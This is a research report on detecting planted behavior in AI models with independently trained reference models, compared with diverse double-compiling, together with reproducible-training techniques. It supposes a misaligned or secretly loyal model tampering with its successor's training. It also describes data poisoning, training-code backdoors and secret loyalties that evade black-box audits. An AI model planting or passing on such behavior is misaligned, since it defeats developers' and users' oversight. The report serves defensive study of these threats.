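# Independently trained reference models as a check for planted behavior in a suspect model

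## Planted behavior, and why a second model might reveal it

An independently trained reference model is a model that someone builds separately from a suspect model, with different data and code as far as possible, and uses to check the suspect model for sabotage. A saboteur may have made the suspect model do something that its users don't know about and that ordinary testing misses. The method has a precedent in software security, where Wheeler, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, proposed diverse double-compiling. This technique exposes a corrupted compiler (the program that turns source code into runnable instructions) by rebuilding it with an unrelated one. Whether the same reasoning applies to models depends on how developers make them and where in that process a saboteur can interfere.

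### How a model is made

The models in this report are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. An image classifier takes in a picture and returns a label. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an early study of sabotaged networks, write the network as F_Θ, where Θ stands for all the weights together. Training is then a search for the weights that bring the network's answers as close as possible to the correct ones:

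Θ* = arg min_Θ Σᵢ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a training example, zᵢ is its correct answer, and the loss function L measures how far the network's answer is from the correct one. Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network. The training code instead starts from random weights (random initialization) and adjusts them a little at a time to lower the loss, using a small batch of examples per step. Two runs with the same data and code but different starting random numbers end with different weights, and both networks can be equally good.

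Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, mostly from the public web. Fine-tuning then trains it on a much smaller set of chosen examples, which teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Because pretraining is the more expensive stage, many organizations download a network that someone else has pretrained and fine-tune that. Their model then contains a large component that they did not build and cannot easily inspect.

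### Backdoors, triggers and poisoned data

Planted behavior is behavior that someone deliberately put into a model and hid from its users. The crudest kind shows all the time. For example, a government might slant a model's political answers to favor the ruling party. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on threats of this kind to the United States, rates such a slant the least worrying form of subversion, because a tester who asks enough political questions will notice it.

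A backdoor is harder to notice because it acts only when the input contains a particular feature or phrase, called the trigger. Gu and colleagues trained a classifier of US street signs that mistook stop signs for speed limit signs when they carried the trigger, a small sticker such as a yellow Post-it note. On pictures without the sticker, the network lost less than 1% in accuracy, so a customer who tested it on ordinary street signs would have accepted it.

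Their formal definition gives the attacker two goals. The backdoored network must reach the accuracy that the customer demands on test data, and its answer on every input that contains the trigger must differ from the answer of Θ*, the network that honest training would have produced. The definition therefore already includes a second model. A customer who had both networks could run them on the same stickered sign and get different answers, but the customer receives only the backdoored one.

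The most common way to install a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or alters training examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) made each poisoned document from the opening of an ordinary document, a trigger string, and random gibberish. Models pretrained on data that included these documents wrote normal text until the trigger appeared, and gibberish after it.

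Souly and colleagues tested how many such documents an attacker needs. A hundred were too few, but 250 sufficed for every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. In the 13-billion-weight model, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A large volume of clean data therefore does not prevent the attack. The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, and their result is weaker evidence of how many documents a subtler behavior would take.

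Souly and colleagues trained each configuration from three different random starting points, 72 models in all, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant the backdoor from all three. Someone who checks a poisoned model by training another on the same data with fresh random numbers should therefore expect the second model to have the backdoor too.

### Secret loyalties

A newer concern is a model that serves someone other than its users. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists hard-to-detect secret loyalties among the ways AI could help a small group seize power. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues) gives the definition that others now use, in which a secretly loyal model advances the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to its operators, auditors or users. The principal might be a hostile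 state or an executive of the company that makes the model.

Secret loyalties differ from backdoors by degree. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the work by Kwon and colleagues, describes two scales, one for how many situations activate the loyalty and one for how much the model's actions can vary. An ordinary backdoor is at the narrow end of both, with one trigger and one response. At the broad end, the attacker specifies only whose interests to serve, and when and how the model acts depends on how it assesses each situation.

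To study planted behavior, Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen-2.5, a freely available language model, to favor one politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would help this politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even where that meant violence. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to bring it out, and in at most 1% of those where a different politician took the same role. Auditors who could only question the models missed the loyalty unless they already knew the politician's name.

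Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 synthetic conversations to install this behavior, many of them counterexamples that taught the model when to behave normally. For comparison, they also trained a plain fixed-trigger backdoor, which worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. There is little evidence from models in public use. Kwon and colleagues point to one deployed model that consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, but a habit like that can arise without anyone planting it.

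### Where a plant can enter, and who could put it there

An attacker can plant behavior at any stage of a model's development. The stage determines who could do it and whether a second model would inherit the behavior.

An outsider can plant behavior in a model by poisoning its pretraining data, because developers collect text from web pages and code repositories where anyone can publish. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing text in public repositories. Their source is a write-up that Pliny co-authored, so the claim comes from the attacker. Outsiders cannot tell whether the poisoned text will survive the developer's filters, and Banerjee and Aarne call the method "spray and pray".

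Fine-tuning data mostly comes from private sources, and poisoning it usually takes an insider, who can also study the filters. Souly and colleagues note, however, that developers often gather this data through outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate.

Someone with access to the training code can plant behavior without touching the data. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) surveys attacks of this kind. In one, the saboteur rewrote the loss function without any knowledge of the training examples. Another changed only the order in which the program read the examples. A third built the backdoor into the network's architecture, the fixed plan of its layers and connections. An inspector who read every training example would find nothing wrong in any of these cases. Insiders, the cloud company that runs the training, and suppliers of software libraries are in a position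 to carry out such attacks.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that, for a simple family of models, an attacker can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random number generator. A client could demand mathematical proof that the trainer ran exactly the agreed algorithm on exactly the agreed data, and could still receive a backdoored model if nobody had certified the randomness. These models keep their random part as drawn, whereas ordinary networks go through many steps of gradient descent after initialization. The paper leaves open the problem of building a backdoor that survives those steps.

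A backdoor in a pretrained network can survive retraining for a new task. Gu and colleagues planted one in a classifier of US traffic signs, then retrained the classifier to recognize Swedish signs, as an honest customer might. The retrained network did 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture.

A trainer can also plant behavior by setting some of the finished weights by hand, and an intruder can do so by replacing the whole file with a poisoned model trained elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about replacement, since developers can spot crude damage to the weights by checking the copies and loss records they save during training. They recommend a checksum, a digital fingerprint of the weight file. Even that would miss the attack that Clifford and colleagues built, which enters when a compiler converts the finished model to run on particular hardware. According to *ML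 models must also think about trusting trust*, a post about that attack on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper, one has to assure "the provenance of the whole chain".

| Route | Who is placed to use it | When a second model would carry the same plant |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Outsiders | It learned from the same collected text |
| Fine-tuning data | Insiders, contractors | It learned from the same examples |
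| Training code | Insiders, cloud providers, library suppliers | It came out of the same code |
| Random numbers | Whoever runs the training | It drew on the same corrupted generator |
| Pretrained part | The supplier of that part | It grew from the same part |
| Finished weights | Insiders, intruders | It is a copy of the altered file |

An earlier AI model could use several of these routes, because developers increasingly have models write code and do research. Banerjee and Aarne count a misaligned AI agent (one whose goals have drifted from its developers' intentions) among the possible attackers, since it might tamper with the training of its successor. A secretly loyal model could do the same for its principal. The check is harder to rely on against this kind of attacker than against a human intruder, because the same earlier model may have helped build both the suspect model and the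 reference.

### What a second model adds

The check assumes that an attacker who tampered with one model has probably not tampered with another that different people built from different materials, so the two should behave differently where the planted behavior appears. The LessWrong essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* applies this reasoning to the leading AI companies. A model has a secret loyalty only if some principal managed to install it, and a single principal is unlikely to penetrate every company at once. A government that distrusted one company's model could therefore give the same problem to models from several companies and investigate any discrepancies.

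The same writer acknowledges limits to this argument. Accidental misalignment may have the same causes everywhere, in which case all the models would go wrong in the same way and agree with one another. Even for secret loyalties, the argument fails if one actor compromises every company, or if one company pulls so far ahead that no comparable model is left to check its model against. The writer thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull that far ahead.

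Experimental evidence supports the narrower claim that a clean twin behaves differently. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), researchers poisoned the pretraining data of models of several sizes and tracked the backdoor through the later stages of fine-tuning. They also trained one model of each size on clean data, using the same process. The clean models gave the attacker's chosen output in 0.0% of the attack tests at every stage and size, and their ordinary skills matched those of the poisoned models.

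A checker can put a second model to use in three ways:

- Repeat the run. The checker carries out the same training again, in whole or in part, and looks for departures. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, have a client give some of the same training steps to several cloud providers, so that a provider who deviates stands out. Repetition catches a dishonest trainer. It also faithfully reproduces any poison that was in the data from the start.
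- Compare. The checker sets the suspect model beside a reference made from other data and code, and examines where their answers or their internals differ. This can expose poisoned data, but two such models will also differ in many innocent ways.
- Vote. Several models answer each input and the user acts on the majority answer. Nobody has to work out which model is at fault, provided that the attacker has not reached most of them.

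All of these uses depend on two conditions: the reference must lack the plant, and the difference must be visible to the checker.

Nobody can fully guarantee that a reference model is clean. *CleanGen* (2024), a defense that compares the probabilities two language models assign to each token and replaces the suspicious tokens, allows the reference to be compromised as long as the same attacker did not compromise both models. The two models are still not wholly separate, because the reference starts from a base model with the same tokenizer (the component that cuts text into tokens) as the suspect model. In tests for *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), which used a clean reference, *CleanGen* cut the success rate of one backdoor from 89.95% to zero. The paper limits this finding to settings where a trusted reference suited to the task exists.

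A comparison can easily miss planted behavior if the checker doesn't test inputs that contain the trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the researchers knew the triggers because they had chosen them, but a checker may not. On one set of requests without a trigger, the fine-tuned poisoned models produced the attacker's output in 0.0% of samples, so a checker who compared them with their clean twins on those requests alone would have found them equally capable and harmless. A difference between two models doesn't prove that behavior was planted, either, because clean models that started from different random numbers or trained on different text also disagree on some inputs.

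## Diverse double-compiling and its counterpart in model training

The idea of checking one system against an independent one comes from a problem with compilers. A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into a binary, a file of machine instructions that few people can read. Users therefore judge a program by its source code and assume the compiler translated it faithfully.

Ken Thompson, who worked with Dennis Ritchie on Unix, attacked that assumption in his Turing Award lecture. He gave the lecture in 1983, according to *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections* (Coffee, 2004), and it appeared in print in August 1984.

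### Thompson's attack

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) describes altering the C compiler to recognize the source of the Unix login command. When it compiled that command, it added code that accepted a password known to Thompson as well as the user's own, so he could log in as anyone. The login command's source looked normal, but anyone who glanced through the compiler's source would have found the change.

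To remove this evidence, Thompson used the fact that the C compiler is itself a C program. An existing compiler binary compiles each new version, so the binaries can retain information that has been removed from the source. He gives a harmless example in which programmers want the compiler to accept \v as the symbol for a vertical tab. The existing binary rejects source that uses \v, so they write the character's numeric code, 11, into the compiler's source and compile it once. The new binary translates \v into 11. They can then replace the 11 in the source with \v, and the binary will fill in the right number whenever it compiles the compiler, even though the number no longer appears in the source.

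Thompson hid his login code in the same way. He added copying code, which recognized the compiler's source and inserted both itself and the login code into the compiled result. This was a variant of a self-reproducing program, which prints its own source. He compiled the altered source once, installed the binary as the official compiler, and deleted his changes from the source. From then on, anyone who compiled the clean source with this binary got another sabotaged compiler.

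Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny will protect you from using untrusted ...". He could have sabotaged an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode instead of a compiler, and he thought sabotage at these lower levels would be even harder to detect.

Accounts differ on whether anyone noticed Ken Thompson's compiler attack. *Trusting Trust*, a set of personal notes that relies on forum posts, reports that he carried out the attack inside Bell Labs and that someone in another department noticed the compiler binary growing by one byte each time it compiled itself. According to other accounts, nobody detected it.

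### How the check works

Recompiling the source with the suspect compiler does not expose this attack, because the sabotaged binary reproduces itself. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose it either, since the compiler misbehaves on only two programs. Compiling the source with an unrelated compiler and comparing the two binaries does not help, because uncompromised compilers generate different machine instructions for the same source. The binaries would differ even without sabotage, and no general algorithm can decide whether two different binaries behave identically on every input.

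Diverse double-compiling (DDC) gets around this by compiling twice. Henry Spencer described the idea in a short posting in 1998. Wheeler later named it, proved that it works under certain conditions, and tried it on real compilers.

Diverse double-compiling assumes that honest compilers produce binaries that behave the same way, not that the binaries are identical. For example, two honest C compilers will turn a small program that prints the result of 2+2 into two different binaries, but both must print 4, because the C language defines what the program means. Many readers think the method requires identical binaries from different compilers, and *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* lists this among the misconceptions that are hardest to shake.

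The same holds when the program is a compiler. Two honest compilers will turn its source into two different binaries, but both binaries are compilers that follow the same source, so they must produce the same output from the same input. That output is itself a binary, so a checker can compare the two outputs bit for bit.

Write c(s, b) for the binary that results when compiler b compiles source s. Let A be the binary of the suspect compiler, s the source that A supposedly came from, and T a trusted compiler from an unrelated maker. In the simplest case, the supplier produced A by having the compiler compile its own source. The check then has four steps:

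1. Compile s with the suspect binary and confirm that c(s, A) = A. A sabotaged compiler can pass this step, which only confirms that the checker has the right source, settings and supporting files.
2. Compile s with the trusted compiler: B₁ = c(s, T). B₁ will almost certainly differ from A, because T chooses its own instructions.
3. Compile s again, this time with the new binary: B₂ = c(s, B₁).
4. Compare B₂ with A, bit for bit.

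Suppose A is honest. An earlier honest binary P of the same source produced it, so A = c(s, P). P and B₁ are different binaries, but both implement s, so they produce the same output when they compile s, and B₂ = A.

Now suppose A is Thompson's compiler. The source s is clean, and T does not insert Thompson's code, so neither B₁ nor B₂ contains it. A does contain it, so B₂ ≠ A.

Some compilers are built by a parent compiler with a different source, p. For these, the checker compiles p in step 2, giving B₁ = c(p, T), and the remaining steps are the same. Wheeler's 2005 paper covered only self-compiling compilers, and his 2009 dissertation extended the method to compilers built by a different parent.

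### What the proof assumes

The proof has to establish that a match means the compiler's executable corresponds to its source code, and that an honest compiler will match. These two results need different assumptions.

A match is meaningful if T translates the parent's source correctly and that source describes a compiler that translates s correctly. The checker must also trust the computer that runs the check, the program that compares the files, and the way the checker obtained A and the source. T may contain bugs or even sabotage, such as triggers for other programs, as long as none of these changes the result when T compiles the parent's source.

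Wheeler considers this much easier to justify than complete trust in T. To get a sabotaged A past the check, an attacker must also have sabotaged T, with exactly the same effect on the result. The defender can choose T after the attack has taken place, or even write a private compiler for the purpose. If the defender repeats the check with several trusted compilers, the attacker must have sabotaged all of them. An older compiler is a good choice because its makers could hardly have planted a trigger for a compiler that did not exist yet.

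An honest compiler will match only if the claimed parent compiled A from s with the same settings. The parent must also produce the same binary every time it compiles s. Most compiler authors want this anyway, since a nondeterministic compiler is hard to debug. If a compiler uses random numbers, the user can often fix the seed. T does not need to be deterministic, because every correct B₁ follows the same source and so produces the same B₂, even if B₁ itself differs between runs.

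The proof that a match is meaningful does not depend on determinism. A nondeterministic compiler may cause an honest binary to fail the check, but it does not let a sabotaged one pass. A mismatch shows only that at least one of the assumptions is false, and the cause may be sabotage or a wrong setting.

### The demonstrations

Wheeler applied the check to four compiler binaries, including the Tiny C Compiler (tcc), for which he used GCC as the trusted compiler. The tcc binaries did not match at first, although nobody had sabotaged tcc, and tracing the mismatch to two faults in tcc took much effort. A bug in how tcc converted numbers from one size to another made it write some instructions in a longer form than necessary. Tcc also stored ten-byte numbers in twelve bytes without setting the two spare bytes, which then held whatever was already in memory. The binaries matched exactly once Wheeler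 had worked around both faults.

Two Lisp compilers written by Goerigk, one honest and one sabotaged in Thompson's manner, provided a test of whether the check would catch actual sabotage. Both compiled a factorial program into the same code, and both reproduced themselves from the honest source. But when given a small login program, the sabotaged compiler substituted its own version. With an existing Lisp system as T, the check reproduced the honest binary and not the sabotaged one. The lines that differed contained the text of the login program, which made the purpose of the sabotage obvious.

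Wheeler tested whether the method works on a large industrial compiler by applying it to GCC, with Intel's C++ compiler as T. He originally planned to check the GCC binary that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but the Fedora project had not recorded enough about how it built that binary. He built his own copy of GCC instead, choosing version 3.0.4 because Intel's compiler could not easily compile several newer versions.

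That check also failed at first. GCC wrote the name of its build folder into the finished binary, so both builds had to use the same folder name. Its build process also reused a library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it, contrary to its documentation, so the finished binary mixed the output of two compilers. After he corrected the build, the result matched bit for bit.

The tcc and GCC trials show that real software can pass diverse double-compiling, and that two stray bytes are enough to make an unsabotaged compiler fail. There is less evidence about how well the test detects sabotage, because only one of the four binaries was sabotaged, and its author had built and published it as an example of the attack.

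### What a match proves

A match proves that the binary corresponds to the source. If the source itself contains malicious code, A and B₂ both contain it and the check passes. Wheeler gives the example of Microsoft Visual Studio 2015 Update 2, which by default added poorly documented telemetry calls (code that reports on a program's use) to compiled programs. DDC would not typically detect that. After a match, however, programmers can look for sabotage in the source, which they know how to read, instead of the binary.

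Checkers also have to review each change to a compiler's source and rerun the check on every release before anyone compiles with it. An attacker could put self-copying code into version 2 of the source and delete it from version 3. A checker who verified version 1 and then read the source of version 3 would find nothing wrong, although the sabotaged version 2 had compiled version 3.

### Matching the parts to model training

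Training resembles compiling in that people prepare a recipe and software turns it into a file that nobody can easily read. Thompson's attack and Wheeler's check both have counterparts in training, but neither is an exact match.

| Compiling | Training | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Training data, training code and settings | Reviewers can read the code and settings, but not all of the data |
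| Compiler | Training pipeline: the software and hardware that run the training, and any models that assist | The pipeline makes random choices that change the result |
| Binary | Weights | Weights do not implement a written program that a reviewer could read in their place |
| Compiler that compiles its own next version | Model that writes code, generates data or grades answers for its successor | The model influences the successor but does not produce it alone |
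| Trusted compiler | Independent pipeline, with different assisting models | A clean pipeline still yields different weights |
| Bit-for-bit comparison | Comparison of answers or internals | Clean models differ too |

The sabotage in Thompson's attack survives only if each compiler builds its successor. AI developers now have a similar loop, in which one version of a model helps to make the next. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that the company's own model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Fortune (2026) reported the figures the same week.

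Anthropic also uses an automated Claude reviewer to check proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they enter the codebase. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. The reviewer is useful against accidental bugs but protects less well against sabotage, because someone who planted a habit of writing a certain flaw could also plant a habit of overlooking it, and the writer and the reviewer may both have these planted habits.

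These are the company's own figures, and they cover its whole codebase, of which the code that trains new models is only a part. Favaro and Clark add that people still choose the goals and that no model can yet design and build its own successor. Their account is good evidence that models write code for the company that trains their successors, but it contains no evidence that planted behavior has ever passed from one generation to the next by this route.

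Planted behavior would also have to pass from one model to the next differently from Thompson's code, which copied itself exactly into each new binary. A model can affect its successor only through the code it writes, the data it generates or the grades it gives. Because the successor also learns from much other material, a narrow backdoor might fade over a few generations. But a secretly loyal model would not need to copy itself precisely. It could try whatever seemed likely to give the successor the same loyalty. Traits may also be passed on unintentionally, because a student model can pick them up from its teacher's outputs, as a later section discusses.

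The attack on versions 1, 2 and 3 of a compiler also has a counterpart in model training. A developer might discover poisoned data in one model's training set, remove it, and train the next model on the cleaned dataset. The next model could still have the planted behavior if the poisoned model had written some of the new training code or generated some of the new examples. A checker would therefore need to know which earlier models helped to make the suspect model, much as Wheeler's checker needs to know the suspect compiler's parent.

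### Why the final comparison fails for models

The last step of DDC depends on both compilers interpreting the source the same way. The C standard defines most of what C source means, and a compiler's developers can document anything else their source relies on. Two correct compilers may generate different instructions, but the programs they produce must do the same thing.

There is no comparable agreement about what a training recipe means. The data, code and settings describe a procedure for reducing the average error on the training examples, but they do not determine how the finished model should answer each question. Runs that differ only in their random numbers or in how they round arithmetic can produce different networks with equally low error. None of these is the correct translation of the recipe, so a checker cannot call a model wrong just because it differs from the reference.

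A second round of training does not remove the differences between pipelines as the second compilation does in DDC. T and the suspect's parent P may work very differently, but B₁ and P follow the same source and so give the same output. Suppose a checker imitates this with models by using an independent pipeline to train a model M₁, having M₁ write code, generate data and grade answers for a further model M₂, and comparing M₂ with the suspect model. M₁ will not do these jobs exactly as the suspect's own predecessor did. It will write different code and examples, and M₂ will learn from them, so the differences will carry over to M₂.

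A likelihood ratio shows how much evidence this costs the checker. It measures how strongly a mismatch should count toward sabotage:

LR = P(mismatch | sabotaged) / P(mismatch | clean)

If all of Wheeler's assumptions hold, a mismatch occurs whenever the compiler is sabotaged and never otherwise, so a single mismatch is conclusive. Two models trained on different data with different code will almost certainly have different weights whether or not one of them is sabotaged, so a mismatch in the weights is almost no evidence of sabotage.

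If a pipeline that an attacker could not have touched produced exactly the suspect's weights, those weights could hardly contain anything the attacker had added during training. But clean training will not produce matching weights unless the checker fixes the data, the random numbers and the arithmetic in advance. The next section covers this kind of exact repetition.

Computer chips present a similar difficulty. A saboteur could alter a chip during manufacture, and Wheeler thinks DDC could in principle apply to hardware. The key technical obstacle he names is the lack of a meaningful test of whether two chips are equal. Real chips have small defects, so a very sensitive test would report differences between two honest copies. He speculates that scanning electron microscopes might help. Better measurement would not solve the problem for models, because a checker can already read every weight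 exactly, and two clean models are not expected to be equal.

Without equal weights, the checker has to compare behavior. It then has to determine whether two different programs behave the same way on every input, which DDC was designed to avoid. Wheeler's checker needs to run the compilers only on the compiler's source, because the output is a complete binary to compare with the suspect. A model's answer to one question is weak evidence about its answers to others, so the comparison can miss a backdoor whose trigger the checker does not know.

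The quality of the reference also matters more for models than for compilers. T can be slow and lack most features of the suspect compiler, as long as it compiles one program correctly. Wheeler counts this as an advantage, since a simple compiler is easier to verify. A simpler reference model is easier to inspect or to train on carefully chosen data, but it will answer many questions worse than the suspect model, and each of these errors will show up as a disagreement between the two.

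### Source material that nobody can read in full

Even if these problems were solved, a checker could at most prove that a model's weights correspond exactly to its declared data, code and settings. That would rule out changes to the finished weights and sabotage by a training pipeline that did not follow the declared recipe. It would not rule out poisoned data, because the poison would be part of the declared data and the weights would still correspond to it.

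With a compiler, the checker can now read the source, though reading it may not reveal a backdoor. In 2003, somebody tried to slip one into the Linux kernel with two lines of code that used "=" where a reader would expect "==". The kernel's developers caught it because their tools flagged a discrepancy, and they could then work out what the two lines did.

Reading is far less useful for checking training data than for checking source code. A pretraining dataset is much too large for people to read, and Souly and colleagues showed that a few hundred poisoned documents in it can plant a backdoor. A programmer can work out what a line of code does, but a reviewer who finds a strange document can't tell from its text what it will do to the model, because each training example changes the weights only slightly, together with a huge number of others.

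DDC deliberately leaves the source code for humans to review. A check for models cannot rely on humans to review the training data, so it has to test the data too. The obvious way is to train the reference model on different data. This removes the poison if the attacker did not reach the new data, but it also means the reference model's weights cannot match the suspect model's.

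## Repeating a training run exactly

The final comparison of diverse double-compiling fails for models because a training recipe does not usually determine every bit of the weights. A developer can make it do so by fixing the random numbers, the order of the data and the rounding of every sum. A checker can then run the recipe again and compare the results bit for bit, as Wheeler does with binaries. Software developers call the equivalent for programs a reproducible build. Comparing hashes of the weights (short fingerprints that change if any bit of a file changes) is enough.

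### Why two runs of the same recipe differ

Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights and to shuffle the data. A program draws them from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. Recording the seed isn't enough to repeat a run exactly, because a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each have their own generator and produce different sequences from the same seed. The order of the data can also depend on the number of GPUs. Each GPU reads its own share of the data, so a run on 8 GPUs may group the documents into different batches from a run on 48.

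The layout of a batch can affect the arithmetic too. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the same prompt alongside varying sets of other prompts. The probabilities the models assigned to the next token shifted, with the largest shifts for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9. Fu and colleagues studied finished models, but their result matters for training whenever another model generates examples or grades answers. A checker who repeats such a run needs either a way to reproduce that other model's outputs exactly or a saved copy of them all.

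The most stubborn differences come from rounding. Computers store most numbers approximately, in a format called floating point. FP16, a 16-bit version, keeps only 11 significant binary digits, so near its largest value, 65,504, the numbers it can represent are 32 apart. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, a study of GPU arithmetic, give an example with a = 65,504, b = −65,504 and c = 1:

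(a + b) + c = 0 + 1 = 1

a + (b + c) = 65,504 + (−65,504) = 0

In the second line, b + c should be −65,503. FP16 cannot represent that number and rounds it to −65,504, so the 1 disappears before a and b cancel.

Training consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which requires computing many long sums. A GPU splits these sums among thousands of threads, and different GPU designs split them differently. Delays in reading memory can also change the order of addition. Some chips compute a × b + c in one instruction that rounds once, while others multiply and then add, rounding twice. When several machines train one model, each computes a gradient (the direction in which to adjust the weights) from its own examples. The machines then add their gradients in an order that usually depends on how the cluster is arranged.

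Each rounding difference is tiny, but every training step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. Let δₜ be the difference between the weights of two runs after step t. For the simplest kind of training, with step size η,

δₜ₊₁ ≈ (I − ηHₜ)δₜ + εₜ

Here, I is the identity matrix, Hₜ describes how the loss curves around the current weights, and εₜ is the new rounding difference added at step t. Differences shrink in directions where the loss curves gently upward and grow in directions where it curves downward.

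Srivastava, Arora and Boneh measured this drift on three types of NVIDIA GPU in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). They kept the software, seed and data order the same and switched on the software's deterministic mode. Repeated runs on the same type of GPU gave identical weights, but the weights from different types moved steadily apart. The finished models from different types had similar accuracy but made different predictions.

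The drift was small compared with the effect of shuffling the data differently. The distance between two models' weights averaged 1.1 when only the GPU type differed and 133.2 when the data order differed. A checker might therefore accept any repeat whose weights are close enough, but this may not be secure. An earlier protocol, proof-of-learning, compared weights within a tolerance, and several research teams found ways to fool it. Since a few hundred poisoned documents can plant a backdoor, a tolerance wide enough for rounding differences might also hide sabotage.

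### Recording how the trainer rounded

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh designed a scheme to protect a client who pays a cloud company to train a model. The scheme is "optimistic" because the client accepts the model unless an auditor challenges it. The auditor repeats the training on other hardware and must get exactly the same weights if the company trained the model honestly.

Their method computes in 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer. Hardware differences affect only the last few digits of the 64-bit numbers, so rounding usually removes the discrepancy. Rounding fails when a value lies nearly halfway between two 32-bit numbers, because one GPU's result may fall just above the midpoint and round up while another's falls just below it and rounds down. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded each value near a midpoint. If the auditor's value rounds the other way,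 the auditor copies the trainer's choice.

The method gave identical weights for every pairing of the three GPU types, both in training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, and in fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights, on Shakespeare. The trainer's work took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, and the auditor's took 1.3 to 1.7 times.

The rounding log took up about 105 MB per training step for ResNet-50 and 22 MB for GPT-2. The auditor needed almost none of it, because it had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, but the trainer could not tell in advance which ones. Srivastava and colleagues did not test training spread across several machines, which is how developers train large models.

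When the auditor's weights do not match, the two parties have to find where the runs diverged. Each party hashes its checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at regular intervals) and arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, in which every entry above the bottom row is the hash of the entries directly below it. If the top hashes match, all the checkpoints match. If not, the parties work down the tree to find the last checkpoint that matches and the first that doesn't, which takes about 17 comparisons for a run with 80,000 checkpoints. A judge then repeats only the training between those two checkpoints, although the auditor has already had to repeat the whole run.

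The rounding log gives a dishonest trainer something new to manipulate. A trainer who knows which GPU the auditor will use can find the n values where the auditor will copy the trainer's rounding choice, and could in principle pick among 2ⁿ slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this is not enough to install a backdoor of the trainer's choosing, because all of those models come from the agreed data and settings. They have not proved this and leave the question for further work.

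A trainer could instead supply a cryptographic proof that it followed the recipe, so the client would not need to find a trustworthy auditor. These proofs are still very slow. For one training step on 16 images with an older image classifier, Srivastava and colleagues give times of 22 minutes for a recent proof system and 6 seconds for their own method.

### Open-1B

In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights, and described it as the first fully auditable open-source language model. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open-1B* that earlier open models such as OLMo came with their data and recipe, but that nobody could confirm that the recipe had produced the exact weights released.

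Gensyn built a library called RepOps instead of recording rounding decisions. Its operations give the same result, bit for bit, on every type of hardware the library supports. Other parts of the training system fix the order of the data and of communication between machines.

| What usually varies | What Gensyn fixed |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | The system computes each one directly from the seed and its position in the sequence |
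| Data order | The seed defines one sequence of text for the whole run, however many GPUs share it |
| Sums inside a chip | All hardware adds in the same order |
| Multiplying and then adding | All hardware rounds twice |
| Numbers extremely close to zero | All hardware treats them as zero, as Apple GPUs already do |
| Sums across machines | The machines combine gradients in a fixed order that a single computer can imitate |
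| Averages | All hardware multiplies by a stored reciprocal, because division can differ in the last digit |

Gensyn trained the model on 400 billion tokens, using 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs for about a month. It released the final weights, the full pretraining dataset, the training and evaluation code, a checkpoint every 100 steps, and a hash for each of the 80,957 steps. It also released a program that lets anyone repeat a step on an NVIDIA GPU, an x86 or ARM processor, or an Apple computer. The program does each of the 48 GPUs' work in turn, adds the gradients in the original order, updates the weights, and checks the result against the published hash.

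Repeating the whole run this way would take a single H100 roughly three years, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each check a few steps. This works only if they cover nearly every step, because a dishonest trainer could swap in different weights during one step and train honestly before and after it. Volunteers who replayed 10,000 steps chosen at random would have about a one in eight chance of including the altered one. A crude swap might also show up as a jump between two published checkpoints, but a careful attacker would try to keep the change small.

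Reproducibility also made training much slower. Standard software trained the same architecture 6.8 times as fast as Gensyn's on one eight-GPU machine and 5.2 times as fast on six machines. Those figures exclude the hashing of every step, which an auditor needs. With hashing included, the reported speeds imply that standard software was about 6.7 times as fast on six machines.

The gap would have been wider if Gensyn had trained in a standard 16-bit format, which ran 12.2 times slower than ordinary software on one machine. Gensyn instead used 8-bit integers for most of the matrix multiplication. Adding integers involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't matter and the chip can use its fastest units.

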